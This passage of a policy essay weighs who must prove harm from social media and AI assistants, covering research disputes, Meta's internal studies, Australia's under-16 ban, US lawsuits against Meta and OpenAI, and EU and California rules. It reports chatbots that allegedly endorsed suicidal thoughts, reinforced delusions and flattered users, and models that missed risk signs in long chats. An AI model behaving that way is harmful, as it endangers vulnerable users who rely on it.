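Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024), where she writes that "serious claims require serious evidence." She reports that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found a mix of small, inconsistent and absent associations. She therefore places the burden of proof on those who claim harm. Haidt and Rausch want readers to judge, as a civil jury would, whether social media is probably safe or probably unsafe.

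Some critics set a much higher standard. Haidt quotes the statistician Aaron Brown, who distrusts any line of research in which heavy users have less than three times the odds of depression. By that standard, nobody could have acted against second-hand smoke, which raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by only about a quarter.

Haidt and Rausch defend the civil standard by comparing the two possible mistakes. They argue that if social media is safe, making children wait until 16 does little harm, but if it is harmful and nobody acts, millions of children will suffer. If the consequences are that unequal, however, the civil standard is too demanding. If missing a real harm is nine times as bad as imposing an unnecessary restriction, a restriction is justified once the probability of harm exceeds 10%, rather than 50%.

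Odgers disputes the evidence, and although she supports considerable reforms to the platforms, she thinks age limits could backfire and that blaming social media could distract people from the real causes of teenagers' distress. Other causes certainly matter. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), the difference in life satisfaction across 47 countries between pupils with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school is six times the difference between light and heavy social media users. This evidence is also correlational, and a government can improve schools and restrict Instagram at the same time.

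Part of the dispute is still about facts. Odgers says that troubled teenagers turn to social media, while Haidt and Rausch cite an American study in which children's social media use rose before their depression did. Official reviewers also seem to have relied on different research. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

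### Why two decades were not enough

By the time researchers took the question seriously, almost every American teenager used social media (up to 95% of those aged 13 to 17). The few who don't may have unusually strict parents or few friends, so comparing them with users could mislead. The products also kept changing, so results from the Facebook of 2005, which students read on a computer, may not apply to an endless feed of short videos on a phone.

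Most studies also relied on teenagers to report how many hours they spent online. In 2021 Douglas Parry and colleagues compared people's estimates of their media use with electronic logs and found a correlation of only 0.38. If the errors are random, they shrink any association with mood in the same proportion:

observed correlation = true correlation × 0.38.

Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% of variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If the errors in teenagers' reports of their own use are random, the true correlation could be about 0.17. But if depressed teenagers overestimate their use, the surveys exaggerate the association. Researchers need the companies' logs to find out which is true. European rules have let approved researchers request such internal data from the largest platforms only since October 2025.

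### What the companies found

In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of pages of internal documents. In one company study, one in three teenage girls said Instagram worsened their body image problems, while 22% said it improved them. Another whistleblower, former employee Arturo Béjar, later revealed a survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week.

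Meta also ran an experiment, Project Mercury, in which a random group of users gave up Facebook for a week. By the company's own summary, they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta stopped the work, and the results came out only when American school districts sued. In internal documents, Meta dismissed the findings as "tainted" by negative media coverage. That criticism has some merit, because participants knew they had quit Facebook, and those who had read that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better. But this was a reason to design a better experiment, and Meta had the money and users to do so.

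| Evidence | Gathered | Made public | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges | 2004–2006 | 2022 | Outside researchers, using student health surveys |
| Four weeks without Facebook | 2018 | 2019 | Outside researchers |
| Instagram and girls' body image | By 2020 | 2021 | Facebook |
| Project Mercury | 2020 | 2025 | Meta |
| Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram | 2020 | 2025 | Outside researchers and Meta |

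Many of these documents are surveys of what users believed or chats between employees, and lawyers chose the most damaging lines. An employee who calls Instagram a drug is expressing an opinion rather than reporting research. Haidt and Rausch overstate the evidence when they conclude from these documents that the companies know they are harming millions of children.

The documents do show a gap between what Meta discussed internally and what it told the public. In 2021 the head of Instagram told Congress he did not believe research suggested its products were addictive. Two years earlier he had been copied into an email to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with statistics on "problematic use". Zuckerberg has since agreed under oath that such use is a real issue for a meaningful portion of users. These details come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's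 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case brought by 29 states. Meta, which had withheld relevant research, argued in its defence that its executives could not have knowingly lied because the science of social media addiction was uncertain. The judge left the question for trial.

### The children addicted to radio

In 1941 an American doctor, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to films and radio crime dramas. Amy Orben opens her 2020 paper on the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics" with this example. In her account, a new technology alarms the public, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the last technology. A newer technology arrives before they can give useful advice, and the cycle begins again.

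This is the best warning against hasty precaution about AI. Adults have repeatedly mistaken a change in children's habits for damage, and a law based on that mistake could deny children something useful. Haidt and Rausch reply that parents today are reacting to changes they see in their own children, but Preston's contemporaries could have said the same about radio.

Orben's history does not prove that the earlier technologies were harmless. Researchers often stopped asking about radio because television had arrived, not because they had an answer. Although Orben is a critic of technology panics, she does not think governments should simply wait. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she and Nathan Matias complained that companies leave safety research to outsiders while restricting the data those outsiders need. They proposed that regulators require less evidence of harm before acting when a company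 is not transparent.

### Australia acts first

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

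Children's use of social media fell much less than this number suggests. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban began and again about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using one, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of those who still had accounts said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives other figures from the regulator that show a larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%.

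Children's sleep, self-esteem and wellbeing did not change. But most children were still using social media, so we can learn almost nothing from this about whether it is harmful.

An independent study also found little effect on use. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over 16, who should differ in little except the ban, and found no clear jump in use at that age. But the study was designed to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, so with 408 participants it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Daily use did fall among 14- and 15-year-olds, from 78% to 69%, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it too early to call the policy a failure.

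The ban has coincided with other changes, and may have caused them. Fewer children now think that those without social media are missing out (36%, down from 43%), which might slowly weaken the trap that Bursztyn's students described. But the share of parents who were unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%, so some children may have become more secretive.

Australia's ban also produced evidence that the permissive regime did not. eSafety surveyed more than 4,000 children before the ban and plans to follow them until the end of 2027, whereas nobody took such measurements before Facebook spread. But Australia introduced the ban everywhere on the same day, so researchers can't compare these children with Australians of the same age outside it. Introducing it state by state would have allowed the kind of comparison that Braghieri made between colleges. Other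 governments are acting before the results are in. Barnes and colleagues note that Britain announced a similar policy in June 2026, when only three-month data existed.

### What carries over to AI assistants

Harm should be easier to measure for AI assistants than for social media. A pupil who expects to feel better without Instagram may report feeling better, but expecting to be good at fractions will not by itself produce correct answers. Trials with individuals are also more informative for AI assistants, because someone who stops using ChatGPT does not lose touch with her friends. Group effects still matter where teachers set harder homework because most of the class uses AI, but a trial could measure them by assigning whole schools rather than individual pupils.

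Haidt and Rausch's claim that children lose little by waiting is less convincing for assistants than for social media. They argue that children have plenty of other ways to keep in touch, but a pupil in a place with few teachers may have no other way to get a patient maths tutor. Australia's experience with social media suggests that an age limit on assistants would reduce use only if companies checked ages properly and children could not use the product without an account.

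Access to data is almost the same problem for AI products as for social media, since OpenAI holds ChatGPT's logs as Meta holds Instagram's. Project Mercury shows why a promise to do research is not enough. A company should register a trial publicly before it starts and commit to publishing the result, so that it cannot drop a study whose findings it dislikes. It should also state in advance how large a loss would matter. Otherwise, the two sides will again disagree about whether an effect of 0.09 SD is trivial or alarming.

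Researchers also have less time than they had with social media, because AI assistants have spread faster. In schools that have not yet introduced an assistant, researchers could test pupils' unaided reasoning, then give a random half of the schools access a year before the rest. Once nearly every pupil has used an assistant for years, researchers will struggle to find a control group, as they did with Instagram.

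## What must an injured user prove in court?

Someone who thinks a product has harmed her can sue the company without waiting for scientists to agree or lawmakers to act. In the United States, where most lawsuits alleging harm from a chatbot have been filed, she normally has to produce the evidence and persuade the court, while the company keeps selling the product. Lawsuits are therefore the main way to prove harm under a permissive regime.

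### Four things to prove

Suppose a student has had ChatGPT do most of her written work since she was 15. At 20 she finds she can't put an argument together without it, and she sues OpenAI. To win in an American court, she must show that each of four things is more likely than not.

An injured user could sue under strict product liability, which requires a company to pay for injuries that its defective product causes, even if the company was careful. But this rule applies only to products, and American courts for a long time did not treat software as one. She can avoid that dispute by suing for negligence, but then she has to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of reasonable care.

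The injured user must also identify what was wrong with the product or the company's conduct. In a strict liability case, this is usually a design defect or a missing warning. In a negligence case, it is careless conduct, such as releasing a model without a test that a reasonable company would have run. She would then also have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and led to a change that prevented her injury.

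Causation has two parts. General causation is whether a product can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's harm. On general causation, the student could point to the Chinese school records, in which exam marks fell after pupils began using AI. On specific causation, she would have to address other explanations, such as poor teaching or never having written well.

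Finally, the user must prove that she suffered damage the law compensates. A broken leg qualifies, and severe depression often does. Courts have much less experience with a claim that someone reasons less well than she otherwise would have.

### Who has to justify the design

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. In many states, the injured person must propose a reasonable alternative design.

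California's Supreme Court moved part of this burden to the manufacturer in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when it seemed about to tip over, and he scrambled out and was hit by falling timber. The loader had no seat belt, roll bar or stabilising legs. The court held that if Barker proved that the design had caused his injury, the manufacturer would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, because the manufacturer held most of the technical evidence. Judge Weeramantry later made a similar argument about France and its nuclear tests.

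Under this rule, the student would first have to prove that ChatGPT's tendency to give full answers had injured her, and causation is the part of her case with the least evidence. If she succeeded, OpenAI would have to justify that design against an alternative, such as an assistant that gives hints first. OpenAI would lose if the evidence on that question were evenly balanced, but it could probably point to substantial benefits of full answers for people who just want a letter written.

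The consumer-expectation test would let the student avoid the weighing of risks and benefits, but it suits other cases better. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the test to products whose minimum safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, use this test against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A jury can decide without an expert whether a chatbot should help a teenager plan his death. The test fits the student's case less well because ChatGPT wrote her essays when she asked, as she expected.

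### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

A case against Meta and Google's YouTube is the best guide to how a jury might treat gradual harm from a digital product. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian whom the court called K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at about nine. Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that she blamed social media addiction for her depression, anxiety and distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

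Her lawyers had to avoid Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, so they blamed design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. Judge Carolyn Kuhl repeatedly told the jurors to disregard content. That instruction is hard to follow, because an endless feed keeps a child awake only if its content interests her.

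Kuhl had also ruled in 2023 that strict product liability did not apply to social media platforms. K.G.M. therefore had to prove negligence and could not rely on Barker's rule.

On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury considered the companies' negligence a "substantial factor" in her harm. In California, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially but need not be the only cause. K.G.M. therefore did not have to rule out every other influence on her life, which weakens Meta's defence that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

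On 9 June, Kuhl denied the companies' request for a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of content. Meta appealed on 7 July, and Google said it would too. A higher court could still decide that Section 230 covers these features, which would make the jury's view of the evidence irrelevant.

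Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta. But *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports 3,137 similar cases in the federal courts alone in August 2026, and at $6 million each they would cost the industry about $19 billion. Many would fail or settle for much less, so this total is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

### What the states won

A day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury found in a case brought by the state that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. A court later ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce the harm, bringing the total to $942 million. When a state sues under consumer-protection law, it generally has to show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly, but it doesn't have to show that a particular app caused a particular child's depression.

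Four other states took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Meta had tried to avoid the trial by arguing that its statements about addiction could not be false, because the standard manuals of mental disorders do not list social media addiction. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in June. It held that a jury could find the statements untrue if Meta had designed its platforms in ways that made teenagers use them compulsively and harmed them as a result. A state that alleges deception can therefore succeed without a diagnosis.

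The trial lasted just over a week. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either restriction. An independent auditor would be able to take concerns directly to the states. The agreement needed approval from the judge, who asked how the limits would protect teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise them, the Daily Journal reports.

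A second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two more teenagers. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one days before jury selection began in late October and with the other on 30 October. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, so that case produced no verdict. A Kentucky school district had settled with four companies for $27 million in May, a month before its trial.

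Settlements pay plaintiffs sooner and spare them the risk of losing. They also leave general causation undecided, so the next plaintiff still has to prove it.

In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, the largest sum so far, for misleading Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. The penalty was unrelated to mental health, and Meta said it would appeal. If the penalty survives, it will be more than 4,000 times what K.G.M. won, which gives some idea of how much more a state can recover for deceiving millions of people than one person can for an injury.

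### Chatbots in court

The first important ruling on a chatbot came from Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, when her 14-year-old son killed himself after a long attachment to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas it expressed. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* welcomed the ruling. The case then settled. Conway's order was an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it.

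California courts may well also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and there the answer would also affect the burden of proof. If it is a product, a plaintiff who proves that its design injured her can make OpenAI justify the design. If it is a service, she has to prove negligence, as K.G.M. did.

The main factual dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI* is over specific causation. Adam Raine's parents have a record of nearly everything that passed between their son and ChatGPT, which plaintiffs in social media cases usually lack. OpenAI relies on the same record. In its response to the lawsuit, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that his death "was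 not caused by ChatGPT." But if the court applies the substantial-factor test, Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts will not settle the matter, because a chatbot can be a substantial factor in a death that also had other causes.

Several 2026 rulings were procedural. In February a California judge consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegations, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful-death suit while an overlapping state case went ahead, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

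By July, OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On 1 December, the families were still fighting in San Francisco over whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

State governments have also sued OpenAI, first Florida in June and then eight more states in coordinated suits on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good reason. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that most of the examples in the suits concern suicide, violence, delusions or dangerous medical advice, but that the suits also mention harm to critical thinking.

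That last allegation is the closest these cases come to the student's complaint. It may be hard to win as a deception claim, because a company that has never tested its users' reasoning has little reason to say anything specific about it. The states would probably have to rely on the broader assurances they also dispute, such as the claim that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable.

### Laws that move the burden

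The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to make such cases easier to prove. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the older rules would apply to it unless a later update changed it substantially enough to count as a new product.

A claimant under the new rules must first show that her claim is plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which for ChatGPT might include records of use and unpublished tests. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

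How much a lower standard of proof helps a claimant depends on the country. German civil courts ordinarily require the judge to be convinced of a fact, so a claimant there gains a lot if she has to show only that it is likely. An American plaintiff gains less, because she never has to show much more than that.

The Directive does not presume damage, however. It covers death, physical injury, damage to property and some loss of data, and it covers psychological harm only if medicine recognises the condition. Julia Smakman, in an essay for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, calls this a high bar even for her imaginary user, whose mental health spirals after months of talking to a chatbot. The student has no condition for a doctor to certify, so the presumptions would never come into play. (In Britain she would fall earlier still, because Smakman reports that British product liability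 law applies only to tangible objects.)

Under the Directive, a claimant normally loses her rights ten years after the product went on sale, but she has 25 years if a physical or psychological injury took a long time to appear. However, a company can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so a lack of long-term research could help the defence.

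In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI. Under its central rule, as described in Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the developer of an AI system that causes harm would have to prove either that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. Developers would also have to warn of foreseeable risks, and courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18. A business that merely offers the system to its customers could be held liable only if it changed the system substantially without permission or deliberately misused it.

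Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group in Washington, doubts that the law is necessary, since existing product liability may already cover these cases. Its stronger objection is that developers who publish models for anyone to download and adapt could be liable for uses they never foresaw and cannot control. They might also lack the money to defend themselves, whereas OpenAI could easily afford an occasional lawsuit. This is a good reason to treat a volunteer who releases a model differently from a company that runs its own assistant, but a weaker reason to exempt OpenAI, which designs and runs ChatGPT and can see how people use it.

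Like Barker, the bill would make the developer defend its design only after the system has caused harm. The student would still have to prove causation.

### A small loss among millions of people

Suppose three years of ordinary use of an AI assistant lowers people's unaided reasoning by 0.1 standard deviations, and ten million people have used it for that long. None of them has a diagnosis or can identify the day the harm occurred.

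Few users could show that they had lost anything. Imagine one who took a good reasoning test before she started and takes an equivalent one three years later. Even if the test has a reliability of 0.9, which is high, chance alone makes the difference between two scores vary by about 0.45 SD:

√(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.45.

A person who had truly lost 0.1 SD would therefore get a higher score the second time in about four cases out of ten.

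She could rely on group statistics instead. In cases about drugs and chemicals, some American courts accept that a product probably caused a person's illness if it more than doubles the risk. If it multiplies the risk by R, the share of cases among users that would not otherwise have occurred is

(R − 1) / R,

which passes 50% when R passes 2. To apply this to reasoning, suppose a court counts people as impaired if they score below the level that marks off the bottom tenth of non-users. The same bell-curve calculation as for social media and teenage depression gives these results.

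| Average loss | Users who count as impaired | Share of them impaired because of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 11.9% | 16% |
| 0.2 SD | 14.0% | 28% |
| 0.3 SD | 16.3% | 39% |
| 0.45 SD | 20.3% | 51% |

If the assistant caused a loss of 0.1 SD, it would impair about 190,000 of the ten million users. None of them could prove by this method that the assistant was the cause, because another million users would have been impaired anyway and nobody could tell the two groups apart. The statistics alone would be enough only if the loss reached about 0.45 SD.

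A user could instead claim only for the 0.1 SD loss, without claiming that it impaired her. If that loss is worth $500 to each of 10 million users, the total is $5 billion, but one expert witness would cost her far more than she could win. A class action would spread the cost, but a court usually allows one for damages only if the questions users share outweigh those that differ between them. OpenAI would point out that some users wanted recipes and others wanted essays, that they used different versions, and that some probably learned more with ChatGPT than they would have without it.

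Users may also struggle to recover damages because negligence law is generally reluctant to compensate lost money or distress without a physical injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should allow more such claims when an AI model behaves much as a person would in committing a serious wrong. He would also let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves that way or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety. A chatbot that urges someone to kill himself might meet his description, but one that writes an essay on request is working as intended.

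Time limits also favour the company. California generally gives an injured person two years to sue. That period can start when she discovers the injury or should have discovered it. If the loss was gradual, the two sides could dispute that date for years.

These problems would be smaller if the harm fell mainly on a few heavy users, such as pupils who have the assistant do all their homework. Their individual losses might be large enough to justify a lawsuit, and the company's logs would show how much each had used the assistant.

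Lead paint is an encouraging precedent for injured users. American courts have heard many claims that lead in old paint lowered a child's intelligence, with experts testifying to the number of IQ points lost. Blood tests showed the children's exposure, and decades of research had established general causation. A group of California cities and counties also sued paint makers without having to prove each child's injury, and the case settled for $305 million in 2019, after 19 years. ChatGPT's logs could similarly show a user's exposure, but there are not yet decades of research on its cognitive effects.

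The prospect of being sued may even delay that research. Ramakrishnan expects it to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. California's rules on warnings add to the problem, because they hold a maker strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if it was known or knowable from the science of the time. Ramakrishnan concludes that relying on lawsuits alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse.

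### Where lawsuits work

Liability works much better for severe injuries that happen on a known date and leave a record. A suicide or a psychotic breakdown is too rare to show up in a study of 1,000 people, but one family can sue over it, and a jury can read the conversation that came before it. The claim is also large enough to pay for lawyers and experts.

Courts can also force companies to hand over evidence that researchers cannot get, such as the results of Meta's Project Mercury. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman who feared her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan violence against her sued OpenAI in April 2026, and that within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs. A court could order OpenAI to produce any unpublished study it has done of its users' reasoning.

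Companies sometimes change a product long before a verdict. Public Knowledge reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive after Adam Raine's death, and that Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18 after Garcia sued. Bad publicity and the threat of new laws probably contributed to these changes. In November 2025, with Garcia's trial still a year away, Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations with users under 18.

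## Who bears the burden for AI assistants under present law?

A lawsuit can begin only after somebody is hurt, but a legislature can make a company produce evidence beforehand. American states have recently begun to do this for chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), says 16 states had passed one by the end of July. Most of these laws concern suicide, sexual content and chatbots that pass for people. Whether any of them protects cognitive safety depends on who must produce evidence, what the evidence must cover, and what happens to the product if the evidence is missing.

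### The FDA and intended use

The FDA's premarket approval system for medical devices can already apply to a chatbot. Medical devices are mainly products whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the agency judges intent largely from what a company says about its product. OpenAI offers Astra for letters and homework, so it doesn't need the FDA's permission, however much Astra affects its users' thinking. A start-up that wanted to sell the same model as a treatment for depression would have to apply to the FDA first.

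The FDA also leaves alone many products sold with milder claims. Its January guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), covers products that promote a healthy lifestyle. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the maker must intend the product only for general wellness, and the product must present a low risk to users and other people. The FDA has long counted mental acuity, such as concentration, problem-solving and decision-making, as a wellness use. So OpenAI could probably advertise Astra as an aid to clear thinking without having to show the FDA that it works.

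In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed chatbots that offer talk therapy. *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen asked the agency to require at least two well-designed randomized trials before a chatbot is sold. The trials could compare the chatbot with a licensed therapist or with drugs. The newsletter cites a 2023 study in which researchers sent chatbots 1,000 crisis messages and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky, though newer models may do better.

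Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues that the FDA should not regulate apps such as Ash and Wysa, because they teach coping skills without claiming to treat any illness, and because regulation would make cheap help more expensive where therapists are scarce. Reason mentions a registration fee of $11,423 a year, though two trials would cost far more. It also reports that 72% of Ash's users felt less lonely in a ten-week study by the developers. People often download such an app when they feel at their worst and then recover anyway, so this figure means little without a comparison group. Reason's better example is Therabot, a chatbot that reduced symptoms of depression by 51% in a randomized trial with 210 people. That trial suggests that what Public Citizen is asking for is possible.

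The FDA has not authorized any generative AI product for a mental-health condition. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on a mental-health app's website, found none among the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It had received hundreds of comments by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

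According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA proposes to rank risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. This makes sense for a program that reads scans, but it would miss much of what matters for cognitive safety, because a pupil who copies answers loses just as much practice when the answers are correct.

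### What the FTC can ask

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 and sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Google's parent Alphabet. According to JCOTS, it wanted to know "what steps, if any," they had taken to evaluate the safety of chatbots acting as companions, and to limit harm to children and teenagers. Such an order requires a company to hand over what it already knows but not to investigate further, so if OpenAI has never tested its users' reasoning, it can answer that it hasn't.

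The FTC has more power when a company advertises a benefit, because the company must have evidence for the claim before making it. Lumos Labs claimed that its Lumosity brain-training games improved performance at work and school and delayed mental decline. In 2016 it paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that it lacked evidence for these claims. OpenAI would face the same rule if it advertised that Astra made people better thinkers. As with the FDA, a company can avoid the burden of proof by making no claim.

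### California's three attempts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first chatbot law, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. This precautionary rule is weak because the operator writes the protocol and does not have to show that it works. From July 2027, operators must report how many times a year they referred users to crisis services, but that number will not show how many people in crisis the chatbot missed.

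A protocol may miss many signs that a user is at risk. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, asked mental health support workers how an assistant should respond to signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. When a user gave all the signs in one message, four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, met the workers' standards in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the user mentioned the same signs in passing over a long chat, those four models met the standards in only 3% to 6%. The other two, both Claude models, did much better, at 59% to 87%. All of these products could have had a protocol and still produced these results.

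The second bill, California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), was much stricter. It would have kept a companion chatbot away from anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, having sexual conversations, and putting agreement with a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, describes it in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) as making companies meet fundamental safety requirements before offering chatbots to minors.

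Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable. If a chatbot encourages disordered eating in one conversation in a million, and children have five million conversations with it a day, its operator can foresee about five failures a day. The chatbot would therefore fail the bill's test, and so would one that was a thousand times safer. A good product could have met the burden if the bill had set a maximum failure rate instead.

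Newsom also argued that teenagers cannot learn to evaluate AI critically if the law keeps them from using it. The bill's author feared that companion chatbots would stunt children's cognitive development. Nobody had run a long trial that could support either claim.

Newsom signed the third bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and even OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because a chatbot that remembers past conversations and can meet social needs counts as a companion even if nobody designed it as one.

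From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use such a chatbot must assess its risks before releasing it, and again before any update that materially changes what it does or how well it does it. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the final text. The company must describe its tests, explain why if it used only public benchmarks, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. If it doesn't do the assessment, it faces penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if the violation is intentional. For a negligent violation affecting 100,000 children, the total could reach $500 million.

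This moves part of the burden of production to the company before release, which no other American law discussed here does for an everyday assistant. But the company doesn't need permission to release the product. An earlier draft of the bill would have required the company to ensure that its chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of the listed harms to minors, but the bill's successive summaries at CalMatters (2026) show that the final version dropped this duty.

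Independent auditors must check compliance, but audits of existing chatbots aren't due until 2029, and the full reports stay largely confidential. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. This exemption partly addresses a complaint, recorded by the California Assembly, that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups.

The assessment must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. A 15-year-old who never learns to write an argument has probably not suffered any of these. Two other rules come closer to cognitive safety. One requires the company to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery. The other limits children to two hours a day by default, though a pupil can have the assistant do a whole day's homework in much less time.

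The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) acknowledged in its analysis of a companion bill that the full effects on children of turning to AI instead of human connection "are unknown". Even so, Adam's Law does not require anyone to find out how long-term use affects children's reasoning.

### New York, Utah and Congress

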